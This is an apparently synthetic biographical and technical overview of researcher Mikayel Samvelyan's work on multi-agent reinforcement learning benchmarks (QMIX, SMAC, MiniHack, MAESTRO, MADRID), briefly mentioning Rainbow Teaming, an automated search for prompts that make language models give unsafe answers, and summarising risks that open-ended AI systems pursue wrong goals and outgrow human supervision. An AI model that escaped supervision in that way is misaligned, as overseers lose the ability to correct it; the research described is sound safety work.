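# Mikayel Samvelyan: from multi-agent game benchmarks to testing the safety of language models

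## Who is Mikayel Samvelyan, and where has he worked?

Mikayel Samvelyan is a machine-learning researcher whose last known post is at Google DeepMind. At the University of Oxford he co-developed QMIX, a method for teaching a team of software agents to cooperate, and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of video-game battles used to compare such methods. While working at Meta and doing a doctorate at University College London (UCL), he co-led Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe answers. The search began as a way to find situations in which game-playing agents fail.

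Most of his work belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the training of an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, the environment returns a numerical reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, his doctoral thesis, gives the standard formula for the quantity that training tries to maximise, the discounted return:

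Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. A γ close to 0 produces a short-sighted agent, while a γ close to 1 favours policies that pass up a small reward now for a larger one later. In multi-agent RL, several agents act in the same environment, as partners, opponents or both. This is harder because each agent's behaviour can change in response to the others', so a policy that worked against an opponent may lose once that opponent adapts.

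Researchers compare RL methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. A high score can be misleading because RL agents tend to overfit, meaning they do well on the levels they trained on and fail on slightly different ones. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing in situations, with opponents or on inputs that it did not meet in training. One way to measure it is to have a program generate many levels, with the walls and monsters in different places, then train the agent on some and test it on others. With several agents, the tester also has to vary the other players. Samvelyan's standard for two-player contests is that a robust agent should do well against any opponent in any version of the environment.

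Open-endedness is the property of a process that keeps producing new challenges from which an agent can still learn. Random noise doesn't qualify, because an agent can't learn from it. Nor does a fixed set of puzzles, because the agent eventually learns all it can from them. Samvelyan argues in the thesis that systems with fixed training data or a fixed environment hit a "learning wall", past which they make no further progress. One of his examples is his own work at Oxford. He writes that QMIX can train agents to cooperate well in the StarCraft challenge, but that the learning then stagnates because the game poses nothing new.

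Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. Attacks on language models usually use adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model give an answer its developers trained it not to give. Samvelyan treats red-teaming as another case of the robustness problem, in which the attacker's prompt takes the place of the unfamiliar level or opponent.

### Yerevan, industry and Oxford

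Samvelyan took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Yerevan State University in Armenia, both in informatics and applied mathematics. His staff profile from his time at Meta AI, *Mikayel Samvelyan*, also lists research and engineering jobs at the discussion site Reddit, the freelancing marketplace Toptal, a company called Mentor, and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Neither that profile nor his homepage gives dates for the degrees or the jobs. The jobs all came before Meta, but it is unclear which came before Oxford and which after.

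At Oxford he took an MSc in computer science and worked in the lab of Shimon Whiteson, an RL researcher. The year of this degree is also missing, but his publications give a rough idea. QMIX appeared at a conference in 2018 and the StarCraft challenge in 2019. Although he had come to the lab as a master's student, he shares first authorship of both papers with Tabish Rashid, one of Whiteson's doctoral students.

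Several people from this lab worked with Samvelyan later in his career. The Whiteson Research Lab lists Jakob Foerster, Anuj Mahajan and Vitaly Kurin as doctoral students and Tim Rocktäschel as a postdoc. Foerster worked on QMIX and, six years later, on Rainbow Teaming. Kurin joined Samvelyan's first doctoral project. Rocktäschel became Samvelyan's doctoral supervisor, but the lab's list has no dates, so it is unclear whether they overlapped at Oxford. Whiteson kept writing papers with Samvelyan well into Samvelyan's doctorate, including a 2023 revision of the StarCraft challenge. Samvelyan's collaboration with Rashid seems to have ended sooner, around the 2020 journal version of QMIX. Rashid finished his own doctorate under Whiteson and, according to Microsoft, joined the company in 2022 to work on agents that play games with people.

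Samvelyan seems to have left Britain after his MSc. His homepage lists courses he taught between autumn 2018 and spring 2020, including machine learning lectures in two successive autumns, but does not name the university. In his thesis he writes that he moved to the UK to start his doctorate, so he probably did his later work with Whiteson's group from abroad.

### A doctorate at UCL and Meta

Samvelyan's doctorate ran from 28 September 2020 to 27 September 2024, according to ELLIS's student profile, *Mikayel Samvelyan*. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of AI researchers with a doctoral programme. It placed him on the programme's industry track, which pairs a university with a company.

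He was a doctoral student in computer science at UCL and, at the same time, a Research Assistant at FAIR, the fundamental-research lab of Meta, which was still called Facebook when he joined. At UCL he belonged to the DARK Lab, short for Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge. According to the lab, it studies complex environments that keep supplying new observations but no reliable reward, so agents often have to create their own curricula. Rocktäschel ran the lab and also worked at Meta.

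The records disagree about Rocktäschel's formal role. ELLIS's *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an older page about the project, lists John Shawe-Taylor of UCL as primary advisor and Rocktäschel as industry advisor. The thesis lists Rocktäschel as the advisor and Shawe-Taylor as second supervisor. The difference probably arose because the programme wanted one advisor from the university and one from the company, and listed Rocktäschel, who was affiliated with both, as the company's. The thesis is the better guide to who did most of the supervising, and in it Samvelyan gives Rocktäschel the main credit for the course of his doctorate.

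At Meta, Samvelyan worked with colleagues who had already turned the computer game NetHack into an RL environment, and he built his first doctoral project on it. Later he worked close to the teams behind Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta also made the main models whose safety he went on to test, which gave his work a direct route into a product but is also a reason to look for outside checks on the results.

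ELLIS's description of Samvelyan's thesis project covers only reinforcement learning, with the goal of training agents that can handle a wide range of tasks and co-players. Three of the thesis's four core chapters fit that description: MiniHack, a toolkit for building small game worlds; MAESTRO, a training method that chooses levels and opponents together; and MADRID, a search for the weak spots of a trained football-playing policy. The fourth, Rainbow Teaming, is about language models, which were not part of the original plan.

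Three people co-wrote the papers behind all four chapters with Samvelyan: Rocktäschel, Minqi Jiang and Jack Parker-Holder. Like Samvelyan, Jiang was a doctoral student who split his time between DARK and FAIR. Roberta Raileanu, who joined Meta in October 2021 after a doctorate at New York University, co-wrote MAESTRO and Rainbow Teaming. Her CV lists Samvelyan among the FAIR doctoral students she mentored in 2022 and gives his topic as open-ended learning for multi-agent RL.

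These papers have up to twelve authors. According to the thesis, Samvelyan led MiniHack and MAESTRO, though Michael Dennis contributed all of MAESTRO's theorems. Samvelyan co-led MADRID with Davide Paglieri, and Rainbow Teaming with Sharath Chandra Raparthy and Andrei Lupu.

Ilija Bogunovic and Julian Togelius examined the thesis. The finished version is dated 18 October 2024, three weeks after the doctorate officially ended. In it, Samvelyan thanks both examiners for their questions at the viva (the oral examination), so this had presumably taken place by then. He posted the thesis on the preprint server arXiv only in December 2025, so some citations give 2025 as its year.

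### Google DeepMind

He moved from UCL and Meta to Google DeepMind. According to the UCL DARK Lab's list of former students, he left in 2024 to become a research scientist there. None of his profiles gives the month. Judging by the end of his doctorate, he most likely started in autumn 2024 or soon after, but he could have started before he submitted the final version of his thesis.

He joined the Open-Endedness team, which Rocktäschel led until 2025. Dennis works on the same team, according to *Michael Dennis*, a profile by the research-mentoring programme MATS. Jiang had gone to DeepMind after finishing his doctorate in 2023, and Raileanu followed in May 2025, so at least five of MAESTRO's eight authors have worked there. The move did not change Samvelyan's subject. *Agent Learning in Open-Endedness* (Samvelyan, 2024), an invited talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS,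 made the same case against fixed data and fixed environments as his thesis.

Raileanu became the team's lead in October 2025. Air Street Press reported that by mid-2026 she was also building a new group, Open-Ended Discovery, which works on systems that find new knowledge, capabilities or algorithms by themselves and improve as they go.

Rocktäschel left to co-found a company, Recursive Superintelligence, with Richard Socher, former chief scientist of Salesforce. The exact date of his departure is unclear. Pratty (2026), in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*, wrote that the company was incorporated four months before April 2026. That would be around December 2025, a couple of months after Raileanu took over the team. The company launched publicly on 13 May 2026 at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence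 emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported that it had fewer than 30 staff.

The company wants to build AI that improves itself without human involvement, using "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation", starting with AI research. The Decoder described the larger aim as fully automating the scientific method. Samvelyan's supervisor has thus built a business on the idea central to Samvelyan's thesis, though the thesis used it mainly to make agents more robust.

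Samvelyan appears to have stayed at DeepMind. A copy of his homepage from February 2026 lists him as a Senior Research Scientist on the Open-Endedness team, a more senior title than the one in the DARK lab's list. ELLIS's member page *Mikayel Samvelyan* still listed him at Google DeepMind in May 2026, the month Recursive launched. Neither is strong evidence, because the homepage copy is hosted on someone else's site and membership pages often lag behind job changes. But they are the latest dated evidence of where he works, so he is probably still at DeepMind as of December 2026, though this is unconfirmed.

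## What did he contribute to multi-agent learning at Oxford, and how has it held up?

Samvelyan's Oxford work was about teams of agents that all receive the same reward after each step, whichever agent earned it. During play, each agent has to act using only what it observes of its own surroundings. Training normally takes place in a simulator, where the learning program has access to the whole scene and to every agent's observations. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution. The difficulty is using the extra information in training to produce policies that work without it.

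QMIX is a form of Q-learning, in which a network estimates each action's value (roughly, the discounted return expected after taking it) and the agent picks the action with the highest value. A team could learn one value for every joint action, which combines one action per agent. But five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and an agent that sees only part of the scene couldn't work out its own action in the best one. Each agent could instead learn its own values and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This is independent Q-learning, and it tends to be unstable because the teammates keep changing as they learn. An earlier compromise, value decomposition networks (VDN), gives each agent its own values and adds them up to get the team's value. Each agent can then choose alone, but a sum can't represent that an action helps only if a teammate takes it too.

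### QMIX

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, started from the observation that simple addition is stricter than it needs to be. Agents can still choose alone as long as the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. With Q_tot for the team's value and Q_a for the value of agent a, this monotonicity condition is:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a

Splitting a team's value in this way is known as monotonic value factorisation. QMIX does it as follows:

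1. Each agent has a network with a memory. It takes in the agent's latest observation and previous action, and outputs a value for each action the agent could take next.
2. A mixing network combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into one team value. Its weights can't be negative, which enforces the condition.
3. Separate networks set those weights from the full state of the game. The state doesn't go straight into the mixing network, because the team's value may rise or fall with any given feature of the state.
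4. Training adjusts all the networks together to shrink the squared gap between Q_tot and a target. The target is the reward just received plus γ times the best team value at the next step.

Only the agents' own networks are needed after training.

The agents can choose separately because switching any agent to its own highest-valued action never lowers the team's value. If the agents make this switch one at a time, the joint action they end with is at least as good as any they could have started from, so it is the best one. In the five-agent example, finding it means comparing 50 values instead of 100,000. The guarantee covers only the team value that QMIX has learned, so if that estimate is wrong, the agents may choose the wrong joint action.

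The paper compares QMIX with VDN on a small game for two agents. At the first step only agent 1's choice matters. If it picks A, the second step pays 7 whatever the two agents do. If it picks B, the second step pays:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

The team earns the most, 8, if agent 1 opens with B and both agents then play B. Rashid and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on 5,000 episodes of random play so that both would see every outcome. VDN estimated the four cells at about −1.9, 2.3, 2.3 and 6.5. It couldn't do much better, because adding the agents' values forces the table's two diagonals to have the same total, and the true totals are 8 and 2. Its highest estimate, 6.5, was below the 7 from opening with A, so agent 1 opened with A and the team earned 7. QMIX learned the table correctly and earned 8.

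If the 0 in that table is changed to a 2, QMIX can no longer represent the table. Agent 1 should now prefer A if its partner plays A (2 against 1) and B if its partner plays B (8 against 1). QMIX can't represent both preferences because it gives each agent a single ranking of its actions, which doesn't depend on what the partner is about to do. Its closest approximation levels the 2 and both 1s to about 1.3 and keeps the 8. In the journal version, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out that this is harmless because the team still picks the 8.

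The error isn't always harmless. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this example:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| **Action 2** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Action 3** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The first action is the best choice if the partner also takes it and the worst if not. QMIX can value the top-left cell, where both agents take the first action, at −12, and then the team settles for 0. *MAVEN* (2019), which Samvelyan co-wrote, addresses this failure by giving all the agents a shared signal at the start of each episode, so that they commit to trying the same plan.

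### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The 2018 paper tested QMIX on six small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. QMIX did best in all six, and its lead over VDN was largest when the armies had more than one kind of unit. In those mixed battles, the QMIX teams learned to block the enemy's close-combat units with their own while their ranged units fired from a safe distance.

At the time most papers in the field made up their own toy problems, which made it hard to tell whether methods were improving. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, turned the battles into a standard benchmark, usually shortened to SMAC. (Both papers list Samvelyan at the Russian-Armenian University, not at Oxford.)

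SMAC has 14 scenarios, none of which involves running an economy or building a base. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in scripted AI controls the enemy. An agent sees the distance, position, health, shield and type of every unit within a radius of nine. It sees nothing beyond that, so it can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a chosen enemy within a radius of six. Healing units heal instead of attacking. An agent has between 7 and 70 possible actions, depending on the scenario.

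The two armies are identical in the symmetric scenarios, while the enemy has extra units in the asymmetric ones, for example 30 Marines against 27. The "micro-trick" scenarios require a particular manoeuvre. In *corridor*, for example, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings can't surround them.

To measure the win rate, the experimenters pause training every 10,000 steps and play 32 test battles with random exploration switched off. Running out of time counts as a defeat. They repeat the training five times and report the median.

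In the first results, QMIX won at least 97% of battles on each of the five easiest scenarios. VDN was close behind on most of these, but the gap grew on the harder ones. In one scenario with mixed armies, QMIX won 69% of battles and VDN won 1%. Independent Q-learning did better than QMIX in a scenario with 24 units a side, winning 99% of battles to QMIX's 85%. On three scenarios, no method won more than 3% of battles.

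The team released its code as PyMARL, which contained QMIX, VDN and three other methods in a form that was easy to extend. Hu and colleagues built PyMARL2 on it, and *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) introduced EPyMARL, an extension that works with more environments. By late 2022 SMAC had over 600 citations.

### QMIX against tuned rivals

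The same group had built both the method and the test, so results from other groups are stronger evidence. By 2021 several other groups had published variants that relaxed the monotonicity condition and reported better scores than QMIX on SMAC. Hu and colleagues found in the code that the variants also differed from QMIX in details unrelated to the condition, such as the optimiser (the rule for updating a network's weights), the network's size and the length of the exploration phase. When they gave every method the same tuning and reran the comparison, QMIX averaged 94.9% on the harder scenarios, ahead of all the variants.

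This vindicated QMIX against its successors but weakened the original case for it. With the same tuning, VDN averaged 91.2%, so much of its deficit in 2019 came from the training set-up and not from the limits of adding agents' values together. The two-step game still shows what addition can't do, but SMAC's battles seem to require little more than addition.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared QMIX with a different kind of method. PPO is a standard single-agent algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, in small steps. MAPPO is its team version, with a value estimate that uses information from the whole scene during training. Yu and colleagues gave QMIX as large a tuning search as MAPPO, and MAPPO did at least as well on most scenarios. The table gives win rates in per cent on some of them:

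| Scenario | VDN, Samvelyan and colleagues | QMIX, Samvelyan and colleagues | QMIX, Hu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines v 6 Marines | 70 | 70 | 90 | 76 | 89 |
| 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings | 21 | 58 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| 27 Marines v 30 Marines | 0 | 49 | 100 | 39 | 94 |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 0 | 3 | 93 | 9 | 88 |
| 6 Zealots v 24 Zerglings (*corridor*) | 0 | 1 | 100 | 84 | 100 |

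The three QMIX columns differ so much that a single figure for "QMIX on SMAC" means little. Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX separately for each scenario, which favors it, but their scores do show that it can win these battles. QMIX did worse in six practice situations from Google Research Football, where Yu and colleagues' QMIX teams succeeded 3–16% of the time, compared with 66–95% for their MAPPO teams.

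Whether the monotonicity condition helps is still in dispute. Hu and colleagues found that it made learning on SMAC more efficient, but *B3C* (2025) reports that dropping it consistently improved results for agents that learn only from recorded games. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops it for agents that learn by playing, and reports better scores than monotonic methods. Without the condition, training could in principle settle on values where the agents' separate choices don't add up to the team's best action. The paper proves that such solutions are unstable if the agents mostly take the actions they currently rate highest, so training tends to move away from them. If these findings hold more widely, they will suggest that the condition was useful but not strictly necessary.

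### SMACv2: winning almost blind

Yu and colleagues also found that on SMAC, agents trained with independent PPO, which doesn't use a view of the whole scene even in training, did nearly as well as those trained with MAPPO. That is odd for a benchmark about coordinating with partial information.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested the benchmark directly. Samvelyan was a co-author, so this was partly a criticism of his own work. They trained agents that received only the current time step and their own ID, and compared them with agents that had the normal observations. The restricted agents could do little more than replay a memorised sequence of moves, so they should fail if the battles vary enough to need a response.

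The nearly blind MAPPO agents did as well as the sighted ones on four scenarios. On several others they did worse but still won often. Counting both MAPPO and QMIX, the blind agents failed to learn a good policy on only four scenarios, including *corridor*. They still had SMAC's list of currently allowed actions, which reveals which enemies are in range.

In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues had a new network predict the team values of trained QMIX teams with every feature of the game hidden. The typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%, so knowing how far the battle had run was nearly enough to predict the values. The 2020 journal paper had listed randomness among SMAC's features, since the enemy's behaviour and the delay between shots both vary. But this variation was too small to matter much, because every battle in a scenario began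 with the same units in the same places.

SMACv2 changes this in three ways:

- It draws each team at random from three unit types.
- It randomises the starting positions. In some battles the armies mirror each other, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents.
- It gives each unit type its own sight and attack range, close to those in the real game.

The blind agents couldn't learn a good policy on any of the new scenarios. Sighted agents struggled too, especially with 20 units against 23. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO on these scenarios, though it used more computing power and MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training stopped.

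Ellis and colleagues also added a harder mode in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is guaranteed to see it later. In the recommended setting, that agent's teammates never see the enemy, so they have to infer where it is from what the first agent does. QMIX and MAPPO both did poorly in this mode, though they came close to solving some of the same battles without this restriction.

### How researchers use the benchmarks now

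Samvelyan also co-authored *JaxMARL* (2023), a library that runs many multi-agent environments much faster and includes SMAX, a simplified imitation of SMAC. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues audited 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including SMAX versions of SMAC and SMACv2 maps. They trained agents with and without memory on each scenario. An agent that sees only part of the scene should benefit from remembering what it saw earlier, but memory improved the results on only 43% of the scenarios. This suggests that SMAC's weakness is common in the field, though the figure covers the whole set and doesn't show how SMACv2 does by itself.

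High SMAC scores also predict performance on other tasks less well than they once seemed to. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many methods with top results on SMAC and Google's football game may do worse than standard baselines on other cooperative problems.

QMIX is now mostly used as a baseline. *MA-JEPA* (September 2026), on agents that learn to predict their environment, runs it with PyMARL2. In *TABX* (2026), a new battle simulator, QMIX beats independent Q-learning on several scenarios, while MAPPO and independent PPO are strong on most.

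SMACv2 has partly replaced SMAC. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), for example, tests agents built on vision-language models on SMACv2 because existing methods already score close to the maximum on SMAC. But researchers still use the old maps. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (October 2026) trains agents on recorded games from five SMAC maps and three SMACv2 maps, the customary selection, so that its scores can be compared with earlier ones. On one of the five SMAC maps, Ellis and colleagues' nearly blind agents had done as well as the sighted ones.

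## How did his doctorate move from building test worlds to searching for agents' weaknesses?

Samvelyan saw a "learning wall" in the StarCraft challenge and other fixed tasks. To get past it, he wants challenges and solutions to develop together, so that a system that masters one problem gets a new one. In the abstract of his 2024 workshop talk, he called the goal "continuous, boundless learning".

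His doctoral projects gradually automated the choice of levels that agents face. MiniHack generates new levels, but the ones an agent meets are still chosen by people or at random. MAESTRO uses a measure called regret to pick the levels and opponents from which the agent seems to have the most to learn. MADRID uses regret to find levels on which an already trained agent fails.

### The case for open-endedness

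The thesis's closing chapter extends the argument to language models. These models learn first from human-written text, which is running out, and then from human ratings and specialised examples, which are slow and expensive to collect. Samvelyan proposes that models should generate their own problems and solutions. He thinks this is feasible because models are good at varying existing examples and have learned roughly what people find interesting. He would start with coding and tool use, where the environment shows whether a solution works. Later, agents could form hypotheses, test them and write up the results. Groups of agents could also set each other tasks and judge each other's answers.

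Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a similar case with a stricter definition. Three of them (Dennis, Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel) also co-wrote MAESTRO. They imagine an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

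- **Novelty:** for any t and any later product T, there is a still later product T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning falls further and further behind.
- **Learnability:** E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the past always helps.

By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for anyone who can model that dataset.

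Two of their examples complicate Samvelyan's argument. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, and a program chose the ones AdA could learn most from. Its new abilities still began to level off after about a month. A task generator can therefore stop producing new abilities if the space of tasks is too small, and the spaces in Samvelyan's experiments were far simpler than AdA's. AlphaGo, the other example, learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go never change, yet Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding new ways to win. So an agent can keep learning in a fixed environment if its opponents keep improving.

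In 2024 Samvelyan wrote that language models were "still unable to make significant novel scientific discoveries", but that is no longer true. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in the proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

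These results count against Samvelyan in one respect, because within about two years language models had done something that he gave as an example of their limits. But the results don't show that fixed data is enough. Hughes and colleagues had allowed that a model might get beyond its data by recombining ideas, provided that something outside the model could test the new combinations. Mathematics has such a test, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. If the models also learned by attempting problems and having their answers checked, their training was close to what Samvelyan recommends. People had posed both problems, however, so the proofs give little evidence about whether an AI system has to invent its own challenges to keep improving.

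Hughes and colleagues also think that open-ended systems bring safety risks beyond those of today's models. Such a system explores aggressively, and it may pursue the wrong goal or create something dangerous. It often has no clear objective that a person could correct, and its products are unpredictable by design. People may stop understanding what it makes. They then can't supervise it, and by the definition above it is no longer open-ended for them. Several systems might also interact badly even if each is safe. Hughes and colleagues consider solving these problems a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. Samvelyan ends his closing chapter with the prospect of superhuman AI but doesn't discuss these risks there.

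### MiniHack: endless levels from a short description

NetHack is an old dungeon game in which the player descends through more than 50 randomly generated levels, fetches an object and escapes. People often need years to win it once. The full game was far too hard for RL agents, and it mixes so many skills that a failure is difficult to interpret. Simpler grid worlds can isolate one skill, such as memory, but they contain only a few kinds of object. In *MiniHack the Planet*, Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021) offered a middle way by building small, controlled tasks from NetHack's parts. Researchers can use more than 580 types of monster and 450 items, and the game already defines how these interact.

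MiniHack relies on a small language that NetHack's developers created to describe levels. A description can leave details to chance, so that every run produces a different level. One example in the thesis, about ten lines long, picks lava, water or ice, draws two rivers of it, adds two random monsters, turns 5% of the floor into trees and places a staircase. Researchers can also write levels in Python and specify what earns a reward. In another example, the agent has to find a wand of death in a labyrinth, kill a Minotaur with it and eat the apple at the centre.

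The team released a set of ready-made tasks and tried standard agents on them. The main one used IMPALA, an RL algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. On the navigation tasks they also tried two methods that reward an agent for exploring. The agents solved many of the simple versions and then failed as the team added complications:

- All the methods solved a small version of a task that involves finding a key and unlocking a room. None solved the large version.
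- None earned any reward on the hardest river crossing, where the agent has to push boulders into the water while avoiding monsters and lava.
- IMPALA learned to use a single object, such as a wand, but made no progress on harder tasks that required a sequence of such steps.
- IMPALA learned to get through two plain rooms, but not once the team had added locked doors, monsters and lava together.

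These agents were trained and tested on the same full range of random levels, so their failures show that they couldn't learn the tasks, rather than that they couldn't transfer a skill to unfamiliar levels.

A further experiment, closer to his larger goal, used PAIRED, an earlier method by Dennis and others in which one program designs levels for two agents. The designer tries to make the second agent beat the first by as much as possible, which pushes it towards levels that are hard for the first agent but still solvable. In this experiment, the designer could put walls, lava, a monster and a locked door into a room of five by five squares. The first agent trained only in these small rooms, yet it improved on the two-room task with all the complications.

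### MAESTRO: choosing the level and the opponent together

Random levels are an inefficient way to train. As Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, points out, the larger the space of possible levels, the less likely a random one is to be useful. Jiang and Samvelyan both worked on methods that select levels by regret, the gap between what an agent scores on a level and what the best possible agent would score:

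Regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π the agent's policy, π* the best possible policy, and V the expected return. High regret means the agent does badly on something it could learn to do well. Regret is zero on impossible levels, because even the best policy fails there, and on levels the agent has already mastered. Searching only for levels with low scores would favour impossible ones. ACCEL, a 2022 method that Samvelyan co-wrote, makes small changes to high-regret levels and keeps the new versions that also have high regret.

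In a two-player game, the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. An open field is dangerous against an opponent who attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be harder against a defensive one. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate this with a made-up game. The table gives an agent's regret for each pairing of three opponents and four environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
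|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| **Opponent B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| **Opponent C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A method that chooses the environment and the opponent separately, each by highest average regret, picks environment 3 and opponent C. Together they have a regret of 0.4. The method misses the highest regret in the table, 0.6 for opponent A in environment 1, because that opponent and that environment both have low averages.

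MAESTRO searches for such pairs during training:

1. It keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training as opponents. Each has its own store of levels on which the agent showed high regret against it.
2. It picks an opponent, favouring the one whose store contains the level with the highest regret. Every opponent keeps a small chance of selection, so that the agent doesn't forget how to play against it.
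3. It then either replays a level from that opponent's store or generates a new one at random. The agent learns only from replayed levels. It plays the new ones so that MAESTRO can estimate their regret and decide whether to store them.
4. From time to time it adds a frozen copy of the current agent to the opponents.

The best possible policy is unknown, so MAESTRO estimates regret. One of its two estimates compares the best return so far on a level with the return the agent predicts. The other measures how far the agent's results exceed its predictions. Samvelyan warns that such estimates can be misleading, for example by favouring levels where the agent did badly through bad luck.

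The team tested MAESTRO on two games. In LaserTag, two players try to tag each other among walls, and each sees only a five-by-five grid of squares in front of it. In the other game, two cars race around a track, and a car gets a larger reward for each section it reaches first. The six rival methods combined two ways of choosing levels with three ways of choosing opponents, but chose levels and opponents separately. All the agents then played each other on 13 LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks that people had designed and none of the agents had trained on.

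MAESTRO's agents had the highest average returns in both games. In LaserTag, agents that always trained against copies of themselves led at first, but MAESTRO's agents overtook them. On the race tracks, MAESTRO's agents beat each rival method and spent less time on the grass. They also beat specialists on four LaserTag levels and three tracks, although each specialist had trained only on the level or track where it was tested, for the same number of updates. This is good evidence that varied training can work better than training only on the test level, though it comes from just two fairly simple games.

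The curriculum also changed in a plausible way. LaserTag levels gained walls as training went on. As the opponents improved, the grids first grew and then shrank, and the smaller grids forced the players to meet sooner.

Dennis proved a guarantee for MAESTRO in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The guarantee applies once training reaches an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. The agent's policy is then a best response across a set of levels that maximises regret, even against an opponent that knows each level's details in advance. If both players can see everything, the policy is also an equilibrium policy on each of those levels.

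The experiments don't meet all these conditions. Both games hide part of the scene, so the stronger result doesn't apply. The racing game also isn't strictly zero-sum, since both drivers earn points. MAESTRO uses estimated regret, and Samvelyan says it is an open question when such a method can be proved to reach equilibrium. The guarantee gives a reason to maximise regret, but the evidence that the trained agents are robust comes from the matches.

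### MADRID: searching for a finished agent's mistakes

MAESTRO used regret to guide the training of a new agent. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used regret to examine TiZero, an existing agent for the full 11-a-side game in Google Research Football. TiZero had already finished 45 days of training on a large computing system, and its developers said it had mastered the game.

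MADRID uses quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ from one another, because a search for the single worst situation might keep returning the same mistake. Here a "good" solution is a starting position from which TiZero plays badly. MADRID's search method, MAP-Elites, stores solutions in a grid called an archive and keeps only the best one in each cell.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. It has a separate copy of this grid for each of 51 reference policies, which makes 8,160 cells in all. The reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's three built-in bots. The search then runs as follows:

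1. It fills part of the archive with random positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players.
2. It picks a stored position, together with its reference policy, and shifts the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. From the new position, it has the reference policy play against TiZero, and TiZero play against itself. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps. (A full match lasts 3,000.)
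4. It estimates TiZero's regret and averages the result over four repetitions.
5. It finds the cell for the ball's new position and stores the position there if the cell is empty or holds one with lower regret.

A team's value is 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. The estimate is:

Estimated regret = V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

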